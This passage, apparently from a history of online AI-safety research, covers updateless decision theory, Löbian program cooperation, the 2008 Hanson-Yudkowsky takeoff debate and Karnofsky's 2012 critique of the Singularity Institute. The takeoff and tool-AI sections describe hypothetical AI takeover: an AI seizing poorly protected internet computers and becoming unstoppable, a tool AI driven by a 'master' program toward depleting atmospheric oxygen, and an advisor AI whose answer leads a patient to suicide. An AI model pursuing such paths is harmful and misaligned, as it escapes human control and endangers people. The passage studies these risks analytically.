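Yudkowsky replied on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He began by quoting Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky had never mentioned that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, and that people had wasted a lot of time guessing. Yudkowsky thought a proper explanation would take a short book, and was not sure writing one was the best use of his time. The post listed starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could rebuild the theory.

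Yudkowsky's main example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know exactly how each one is built, so a standard causal diagram treats your remaining uncertainty about the two machines as independent. But if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you also know what the Venus one shows. He concluded that the diagram needs an extra node for the unknown result of the calculation, with both displays depending on it.

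In timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the result of the computation it carries out, including in every copy and simulation of that computation. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction and the agent's action both depend on that result, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not depend on the result, so the agent smokes.

Timeless decision theory does not solve counterfactual mugging, because a timeless agent chooses the best action given what it knows. Once it knows that the coin landed heads, it no longer counts the prize on tails. Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems.

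A commenter found a different weakness using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, both get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega has two AIs that use timeless decision theory, you submit a third, and each AI plays without knowing which of the others it faces. If yours uses causal decision theory, it defects. A timeless AI reasons that cooperating gets it 5 half the time and 0 half the time, or 2.5 on average, while defecting gets it only 1 because either opponent would defect too. So it cooperates, and your AI gets 6, where a timeless AI in its place would have got 5.

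Yudkowsky replied that his theory covered only cases where the other side responds to what you decide, not to how you decide it, but granted that the dilemma was interesting. The comment thread let a reader raise the objection before there was a finished paper.

### Who got the credit on the forum

The participants openly discussed who deserved credit, and several credited others. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai and said that he had discussed only a narrower version with Bostrom, about agents who care about copies of themselves, and had not thought of applying the same reasoning to every update. He thought that counterfactual mugging came from Gary Drescher, the AI researcher who later posed "agent simulates predictor". Dai corrected him, saying that Nesov had come up with both the puzzle and its updateless solution. Dai took credit only for understanding Nesov and restating the solution more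 clearly.

Drescher then joined the discussion. His 2006 book *Good and Real* had a similar case, in which you know the large box is empty and should still leave the $1,000 behind. He also argued there for using the original probabilities of the coin flip. He called Nesov's version simpler and more dramatic than his own, and the forum's analysis more formal.

For a while Yudkowsky called the result "Nesov-Dai decision theory" as a compromise, but Dai's name stuck. In May 2010 a newcomer wrote an introduction titled *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, though the newcomer also credited Nesov when a reader suggested sending the analysis to a journal.

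Nesov had published a LessWrong post on counterfactual mugging in March 2009, but he had made much of his case for deciding without updating in scattered comments that few people could follow. Dai told him that readers almost had to have the same idea already to understand him, and advised him to write longer posts. Nesov's post and timestamped comments earned him credit from the people in the thread, but most of the lasting credit went to the person who wrote up the theory, much as it would have at a journal.

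### Repairs and unsolved problems

Dai found a mistake in the theory in February 2010. In his example, Omega makes a copy of you and gives the two copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each has to choose A or B without talking to the other, and both get $10 if they choose differently. Dai's original agent works out what follows if it returns A for the input "1". If the other copy must return A too, both always get nothing. If the other copy must return B, A and B look equally good, so the agent might as well pick A. The other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so both get nothing.

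The repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses a table that gives an answer for each number before it looks at its own number. This game has four possible tables, and two of them win. Both copies settle on the same winning table, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Dai doubted that this would help agents with different source code and different goals, because reasoning about what one's copies would do had failed even when everyone wanted the same thing.

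The mistake had been public for six months when the author, rather than a commenter, found it. The commenters were perhaps still working out what the theory said. Several readers of the May 2010 introduction could not follow it, and one came away more confused. The newcomer insisted that there was little to explain: you choose the strategy with the greatest expected utility, using the probabilities you had before you observed anything. In November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a frequent contributor who posted as cousin_it, made another attempt to explain the theory, which he had fully understood only two days earlier.

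The "agent simulates predictor" problem, which Drescher posed on the private decision theory list in April 2010, was more serious. It is Newcomb's problem with a weak Omega and an AI with far more computing power. The AI can simulate Omega and learn its prediction. The contents of the closed box then no longer seem to depend on the AI's choice, so it takes both boxes. Omega cannot simulate the AI, but it can work out that the AI will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty. The AI gets $1,000, while a person who cannot simulate Omega takes one box and gets $1 million.

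Slepnev's post on Drescher's problem appeared in May 2011, but he had already described the problem publicly in a comment under his November 2010 explanation. The closed list therefore kept it from outsiders for about seven months, not the thirteen that the posts alone would suggest. In the 2009 discussions, Dai had published and added to "the pile of unsolved problems" a closely related case, in which one program simulates another before they play the Prisoner's Dilemma and both end up defecting.

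Some commenters in that 2010 thread thought the problem was badly posed. One argued that the weak Omega is no different from a rock, since its prediction does not depend on what the agent does. Drescher answered that the prediction does not depend on the agent in the sense of dependence that updateless decision theory uses, but this is no reason to think the theory uses the right sense.

### Programs that search for proofs

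Dai had not specified how his "mathematical intuition" worked, and in 2010 several people tried to replace it with an explicit procedure. Their agent has access to its own source code and to the program that describes the world. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I choose A, I get $5", then takes the action with the best proven result.

Slepnev's list of open problems includes a case where this fails. Option A pays $5 and option B pays $10, and either pays another $1 if anyone ever proves a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. B is obviously better, but the agent cannot prove exactly how much either option pays. Another participant suggested letting it prove ranges instead, $5 or $6 for A and $10 or $11 for B. Someone else immediately described a case where ranges are not enough. In that case, A pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P ≠ NP, and B pays $10, plus $5 if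 anyone ever proves that P = NP. (P = NP is the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) The ranges now overlap, since A pays $5 or $11 and B pays $10 or $15, and the commenter thought A was probably the better choice.

By 2012, LessWrong had posts on agents written as formulas of arithmetic and on a version of updateless decision theory with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever finish. None of this work showed how to estimate what would follow if a computation had a different result from its actual one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found the same gap when he later refereed a paper on a successor theory.

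The proof searches worked better on the narrower question of whether two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Reformalizing PD*, an early LessWrong post, programs could learn about an opponent only by simulating it. A clever program could need more steps than the simulation allowed, which would make it look exactly like a program that always defects. If both programs simulate each other in full, neither ever finishes.

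An easier option for a program that reads source code is to cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. This is safe but brittle, since one extra comment in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect. In his 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev wanted a rule that would also work between a human-made AI and a completely alien one. He started from a strategy of Yudkowsky's and turned it into a puzzle about programs that check every proof up to some length.

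### Why two such programs cooperate

LessWrong users later gave the name FairBot to a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proofs are reliable. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems they might both cooperate or both defect.

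They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for "the system contains a proof of X". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □X → X ("if X is provable, then X is true"), then it also proves X. The system can therefore prove □X → X only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because □X → X looks as if it should hold for every X.

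Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. The proof goes as follows:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So □A → B, and in the same way □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

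No similar argument shows that both programs will defect, because neither acts on a proof that the other will defect. For programs that stop after a fixed number of steps, the argument for mutual cooperation needs a version of the theorem that covers proofs of limited length.

FairBot's one obvious fault is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get more by defecting. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs a slightly stronger system, with the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires the extra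 axiom.

The table shows what each program does. CliqueBot is the one that compares source code.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same program written differently | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues did not think they had shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Real opponents do not exchange perfectly reliable source code, and the proof searches might take far too long.

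### Who got the credit in the paper

The paper credits its central result, the FairBot theorem, to an unpublished draft by Slepnev and reproduces the proof with his permission. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), a shorter version that LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues presented at a workshop, dates the draft to 2012.

When Patrick LaVictoire announced the preprint on LessWrong, he wrote that Slepnev had introduced the algorithm in a 2010 post, under the username cousin_it, and that the whole paper originated in LessWrong ideas about decision theory. The paper's later date, 2012, may refer to a full written proof rather than to the algorithm itself. Still, someone who read only the paper would date Slepnev's work two years late and would not know that it began on a forum.

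The other contributors received less credit. Dai, Nesov and Drescher are among the 15 people thanked in the acknowledgments for commenting on results and drafts. The 20 references include Drescher's book and Slepnev's draft, but no LessWrong post and nothing by Dai or Nesov. For the decision theories that inspired the work, the paper refers readers to Drescher and to a 2013 comparison by Alex Altair. Omitting Dai, Nesov and the LessWrong posts is partly reasonable, because the theorems do not rely on updateless decision theory. But it also fits the prediction that formal papers will cite whoever wrote up an idea in a form that looks like a paper.

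Muehlhauser's history has a similar gap. A commenter objected to his account of this work, and the posts from August 2009 support the objection. They show that Yudkowsky already had his theory and that Nesov and Dai came up with the solution to counterfactual mugging. Muehlhauser's corrected wording is accurate about Yudkowsky, but it doesn't mention Dai or Nesov, and it links to two LessWrong posts for the newer results without naming their authors.

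### Earlier academic work

Academics had already studied programs that read each other's code. R. Preston McAfee described the CliqueBot solution in 1984, and J. V. Howard published it in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004 and named the subject program equilibrium. When Slepnev wrote in 2010 that "so far we only knew" how to get cooperation by having programs recognize their copies, the method had been in print for at least 22 years. Barasz and colleagues cite all three academics, but by then LessWrong users had been discussing the subject for more than four years.

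This counts against the idea that volunteer readers will notice overlooked precedents. Journals did not prevent duplication either, since Howard and McAfee had the idea independently. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

Academics were working on the same weakness at the same time. In 2011 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge published a method that lets a program's choice depend on its opponent's behavior instead of its text. According to Barasz and colleagues, this method often gives several answers or none, whereas their own always gives exactly one. The forum participants therefore came late to the problem but improved on the earlier work.

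Another precedent, related to updateless decision theory, is the philosopher Christopher Meacham's 2010 paper "Binding and Its Consequences", on agents who would do better if they could bind themselves in advance. It appeared too late for Dai's August 2009 post to cite, but neither of the 2014 papers mentions it.

### How long each step took

| Date | Step | Where | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
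| August 2009 | Dai's updateless theory | LessWrong post | |
| 19 August 2009 | Yudkowsky's summary of his own theory | LessWrong post | At most 18 days |
| 19 February 2010 | Dai's repair | LessWrong post | 6 months |
| April 2010 | "Agent simulates predictor" | Private list | 2 months |
| August–September 2010 | Agents that search for proofs | LessWrong posts | 4 months |
| November 2010 | "Agent simulates predictor" made public | LessWrong comment | 2 months |
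| 2012 | Slepnev's draft | Unpublished | 1 to 2 years |
| April 2013 | Start of the joint paper | MIRI workshop | 4 to 15 months |
| January 2014 | Six-author paper | Preprint | 9 months |

Work moved quickly until November 2010. Dai repaired the original post in less time than a journal would probably have taken to print it. After that the public work slowed, and the final advance came from an in-person meeting. LaVictoire had earlier posted an agent on LessWrong that did almost everything PrudentBot does but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates how any two such agents will act toward each other. This suggests that once the problem was clear, a few people with good software and time together made more progress than an open thread.

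Readers still caught things that the authors and earlier posters had missed. Slepnev had posted an algorithm, "freaky fairness", for dividing gains among any number of players, and he later credited the user benelliott with showing that it was wrong for games with several players. Under LaVictoire's announcement, a reader described a family of opponents that PrudentBot handles badly. The simplest member always cooperates. Each of the others simulates its opponent against the member one level down and copies what the opponent did. PrudentBot defects against the simplest member, so the next one defects against PrudentBot, and so on up the levels. An agent that gives up a little at one level can have mutual cooperation at every level above it. Neither 2014 paper includes the example.

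Journal publication took much longer. Barasz and colleagues had written that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and left the details of realistic programs to the reader. Andrew Critch, one of the people they thanked, proved a new theorem of this kind in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). According to the reference list of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's work in 2019, nine years after Slepnev's post. By then the result was spreading beyond the forums. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the FairBot proof again.

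### Would the theory exist without the forums?

The record supports much of Dai's statement that updateless decision theory would probably not exist without the forums. Dai wrote the post because Yudkowsky had not published, and took the central puzzle and its solution from Nesov's writing on LessWrong. Dai had been posting to mailing lists since 1994, but the theory appeared within six months of LessWrong's opening.

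The idea itself may not have needed a forum. Drescher had argued for something similar in a book three years earlier. Nesov said his approach did not seem new to him, since it only applied ordinary expected utility to a whole strategy instead of a single action, and another commenter had the same impression. An academic philosopher might well have worked out a similar theory, though probably without the programs and perhaps without an interest in AI.

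This case also cannot show how often threads succeed, because it is well known for producing a theory and a paper, and nobody has counted the threads that produced neither. The same few people talked in public, on a private list and at workshops, so it is unclear which setting mattered most. The results were uneven too. Slepnev's list from November 2010 had five open problems, including the game with three AIs, "agent simulates predictor" and the general case of programs that know each other's source code. When Dai reviewed the list thirteen years later, four were still open, and Dai was unsure about the other.

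## Two open disputes: the 2008 takeoff debate and the 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

A single counterexample could prove someone wrong in the decision theory threads, but two other arguments among the same people had no such test because they concerned machines that nobody had built. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would overtake people. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute's work would probably have no effect on the danger from AI, and would increase it if it had any. Enough time has passed to compare both arguments with later events.

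### Hanson: gains spread across an economy

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The debate about it began on Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008 and lasted about two months. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 52 posts by the two men and three by guests. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

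Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff make tools that help them make better tools. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries and, in effect, take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools do improve one another, but these bursts of improvement usually run out. He thought no more than three in human history had changed the growth of the world economy much: the modern human brain, farming and industry.

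Hanson knew of nothing closer to UberTool than Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had a head start on the most powerful invention of the century and a skilled team to exploit it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think a few more insights would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

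If AI is similar, a project that gets ahead will still depend on other people's work, and they will copy it. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows if past wins make future wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had produced more equal results than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily.

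Hanson thought the next jump in growth would probably come from emulations, software copies of human brains that would quickly transform the labor market because anyone could copy a worker cheaply. He doubted only that one small group would capture most of the gains.

### Yudkowsky: improvement inside one system

Yudkowsky thought one group could. His scenario, as he described it during and after the 2008 debate, goes roughly like this:

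1. A small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and writes an AI program.
2. The program becomes good enough at programming to improve its own code.
3. The improved program is better at finding further improvements, so these arrive faster. Engelbart's team had better tools each year but the same brains, whereas the AI improves the part that does the thinking.
4. The AI takes over poorly protected computers on the internet, so it doesn't have to wait for better hardware.
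5. It invents technologies such as molecular manufacturing, and people can no longer stop it.

His evidence came mostly from biology. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees do no science, so a small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Natural selection, a simple process that involves no understanding, still produced the human mind.

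In 1996, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had presented a simpler version of the argument. Computing speed doubles every two years, so once AIs do the research, it should double every two years of their subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. During the debate he distanced himself from this argument, since nobody can extrapolate a hardware trend forever and he now expected better software to matter more.

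### Where they talked past each other

In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) found that Hanson and Yudkowsky accepted different kinds of evidence. In his account, Hanson preferred to find a past trend and extend it, while Yudkowsky preferred to work out how something operates and deduce what it would do. Häggström considered both exceptionally sharp but was somewhat more convinced by Yudkowsky. He thought Hanson's three jumps in growth were too few to support a forecast. But one of Yudkowsky's replies, that surprising things have happened before, reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too.

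Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even about which past events counted as precedents. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two previous successful takeovers of the world, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. Hanson considered those two of the three main examples.

The comment thread on Hanson's list of factors worked well for fixing the wording and extending the list, but it brought him and Yudkowsky no closer on the most important point, "recursivity". Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was misusing the word "friendliness", and Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. One was recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. Yudkowsky thought this helped explain why human brains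 had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it.

Häggström made Hanson's objection more precise with the example of word processors. Researchers spend some of their time writing, so a better word processor makes them slightly faster at research, including research on word processors. This did not set off an explosion because writing is only a small part of research. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Suppose writing takes 2% of the work and an AI's thinking will one day account for 90%. Even an infinitely fast word processor would then speed up research by only about 2%, while an infinitely fast AI would speed it up tenfold and no further, because the remaining 10% of the work would take as long as before.

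By this calculation, an AI has far more room to improve than a word processor, but the feedback still eventually stops. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the AI also speeds up the remaining 10%. Häggström thought it might, but was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered the objection.

Two guests joined the debate. Carl Shulman argued that emulations could also cause a sudden takeoff, so Yudkowsky might be right about the danger even if Hanson was right about the technology. James Miller, an economist, considered what would happen if the first emulations ran on computers worth billions of dollars.

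Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed at length why they disagreed. According to a theorem of Robert Aumann's, two rational people who know each other's estimates of a probability, and know that they know them, must end up with the same estimate. Both men took their continued disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was being irrational. Häggström pointed out that the theorem also assumes that both people started with the same probabilities, and nobody has shown which starting probabilities are correct.

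### What came out of the debate

Neither man changed his mind about the main question. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists what followed. The two debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In spring 2012 Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, to summarize the arguments, and Sotala had a draft by November. MIRI published the roughly 730-page book in 2013. Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, "I Still Don't Get Foom".

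Critics of forum research complained that nobody turns long threads into something later readers can use. Sotala did summarize the 2008 debate, but four years later and at the Institute's request. Häggström considered the 56-page summary competent and fair but could not see why the book needed it. The book leaves out all comments by other readers, although Hanson had thanked them on the second day for "lots of thoughtful answers." To find those comments, readers have to follow a link to each original post.

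Häggström got more from the book's last chapter, a technical report of about 150 pages in which Yudkowsky restates his case more rigorously and adds new ideas. Hanson was writing a book about emulations and sent the draft privately to critics, including Häggström, the same practice that academics had described to Vance. The debate therefore probably worked better as preparation for longer works than as a way to reach agreement.

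### Karnofsky and Tallinn's emails

Karnofsky's dispute with the Institute also began in private. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute, and they continued by email for six weeks. They later published the whole exchange in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply at all to what would actually happen.

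Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that if nobody knows how bombs work, suggestions for the bomb squad are not much use. He also doubted that an advanced AI had to act in the world at all, and proposed a program modeled on Google Maps that would:

1. work out what the user wants;
2. predict the result of each possible action, using a fixed set of data;
3. score the results;
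4. show the user the best plan, with an explanation.

Google Maps shows a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn thought a program that only gave advice in this way would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next step and then carried out that step. For example, the master program could query it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because its owner could use it to seize power, which research on friendly goals would not help prevent.

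At the end, Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's view as at least 99% confidence that the first general AI would resemble Google Maps, would have no side effects and would not be used to build a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after considering the other evidence. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the combined probability to be 99%, and about 46% for it to be 10%.

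Karnofsky and Tallinn still disagreed, but they had identified a specific claim to disagree about, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had not done as clearly in 52 posts. One reason may be that Tallinn left many of Karnofsky's points unanswered to keep the discussion focused, which is harder to do in front of readers who may take silence as a concession. Karnofsky also found that they learned more about each other's views by email than by phone. When he felt that the remaining disagreement depended on philosophy and guesses about how people would behave, he suggested publishing the emails so that others could comment.

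### The 2012 critique

A year later, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* only on LessWrong, because he expected everyone interested to see it there. He explained that GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute and that he did not plan to recommend it. He had three main objections.

- **A "friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous.** Suppose the Institute built an all-powerful AI with goals it considered safe, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument. Karnofsky still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them first. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and then discover that the proof, or the definition of security, was wrong.
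- **The Institute had ignored "tool AI".** An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that people could use a very capable tool to study safety before they built any agent.
- **The Institute's scenario required too many things to go as expected.** Less general AI might change the world so much that early theories no longer mattered. He was over 90% sure that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

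He also criticized the organization, saying it had few impressive supporters, published little and rarely tested itself on anything where outsiders could measure success. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget.

Karnofsky warned that he might not read every comment, because comments take only a few minutes to write and he could receive too many. In the post, he listed other ways that were more likely to change his mind. Dai had argued that forum readers can use votes to sort good comments from bad ones, but Karnofsky was not willing to rely on votes for a decision about money.

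Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, the post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong. The votes are good evidence that the site's users, many of whom supported the Institute, would reward an outsider for criticizing it, but weaker evidence that they thought he was right, since several of the admiring comments praised his tone and effort.

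### The replies

Yudkowsky answered only the argument about tools. He wrote that Google Maps does not compare every possible route, and that no program could compare every possible plan for curing a disease. A program has to search cleverly, and a very capable search might involve inventing new methods and writing new programs. The user might also be unable to check the answer, such as a prediction that a certain DNA sequence will produce a cure for cancer.

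Requiring the program to make its plans understandable or its predictions accurate does not remove the danger. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The program correctly predicts both the death and the patient's reaction to the reply.

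He also denied that the Institute had been careless. Prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of tool AI as the obvious solution either, and other people kept proposing different "obvious" solutions. Plenty of software already acted without human approval, including programs that trade shares and systems that stop cars from skidding. Whichever design was safest, somebody would need the mathematical skill to find its faults, and the Institute existed to employ such people.

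Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator made a similar point from experience. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible, because that saved him work. He expected tools to become agents in the same way.

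The debate continued in the comments, where Karnofsky said he thought programmers could usually build a display that lets people understand what a program is doing. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and nobody could easily say why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its builders did have good ways of understanding it. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could have checked this, but they went back to arguing about which comparisons were fair, much as Yudkowsky and Hanson had.

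Readers had trouble following the debate. One felt like an "independent everyman watching a political debate", his opinion changing with each new argument because he could not judge any of them. Another agreed and said he could only judge by presentation and by what sounded sensible. The discussion was also so long that Paul Crowley, a LessWrong user, split Karnofsky's objections into separate posts, including *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that each would get proper attention. Volunteers had found good objections and supplied good examples, but most readers had no way to tell from the thread who had won.

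### What the Institute and Karnofsky changed

The Institute conceded most on management. In the comments, Muehlhauser described improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and closer checks on its bank accounts. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the Institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organization and had hoped to find others who could.

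The post deserves only part of the credit, because many of these changes came before it. The Institute had appointed Muehlhauser six months earlier, and at least one improvement to its finances followed a hire in December 2009. Karnofsky had raised some of his complaints with staff in 2011, which may have helped, but how much is unclear from the thread. The thread did make the Institute's leaders publicly admit the organization's faults, and it gave donors a record for judging later progress.

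The two sides stayed in touch. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked who was doing what at the Institute, by then called MIRI. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of open problems as soon as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger, though the thread does not seem to have been the main reason. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled wondering why so few experts seemed worried. He had guessed that they had good reasons they did not bother to explain, including the difference between tools and agents. He gave up this view as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and heard reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He still had doubts about MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy,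 the foundation he then led, had outside experts review it in 2016.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Another outsider, Garfinkel (2022), used the old posts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue that readers should not give this estimate more weight than the estimates of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time.

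Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites were fairly clearly wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected that by 2010 nanotechnology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticized the takeoff scenario, in which a team in a basement needs little computing power, and said that Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive.

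Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and had not read some of the works carefully, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something. Some corrections are needed. He dates the remark about the basement to 2008, but the page he cites is in the transcript of the 2011 live debate. He also writes that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. His footnote shows that Hanson had raised this number and that Yudkowsky thought it did not sound right, except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected it to take some years to reach a critical point, followed by a 100- to 1,000,000-fold improvement before nanotechnology. This forecast is still extreme, but less so than Garfinkel's main text suggests.

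The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the conclusion. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that anyone who does pioneering work will get some things badly wrong. He argued that cautious people have better records partly because they make fewer big claims. Ngo credited Yudkowsky with seeing early which questions mattered, and noted that the effective altruism movement had moved a long way toward his views. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually original and still give poor estimates.

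Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, explained why the estimates matter. Suppose a donor wants to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, the donation helps in only one future in 10,000, but if the chance is below 50%, it helps in more than half. Ngo would have corrected for Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of ignoring him. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else is 10% sure. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about twice everyone else's figure, a difference Ngo considered small for a decision about grants.

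Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his claim about trust more explicitly or dropped it. The review was possible because Yudkowsky had argued in public and the records survived. Researchers who discussed these questions only in private have left no comparable record for critics to check.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Both debaters were wrong about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky had expected a small team with a few insights and little computing power, but progress came from training large neural networks with huge amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel considers this closer to Hanson's side of the argument. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which looks like a dead end. He had also expected brain emulations, which still do not exist.

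Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of his error. In a 2021 discussion with Tallinn, *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, he wrote that neural networks had improved and become general much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. That is a reasonable lesson about speed, but it does not support his claim that a project would need few resources.

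Hanson's prediction about who would benefit has been more accurate so far. Several companies have AI models of similar ability, they learn from one another's methods, and people in many industries use the results. No project has pulled so far ahead that the others cannot catch up.

However, the feedback that Yudkowsky called recursivity has begun. AI companies now use their own models to write code and help with research, so each model contributes something to the next. By the earlier formula, AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the speed of research.

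So far this fits both accounts. Yudkowsky would expect the gains to become larger and faster, while Hanson would expect them to spread to competitors and to level off as other parts of the work limit progress. Better evidence will be whether each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last and whether any one company's lead keeps growing.

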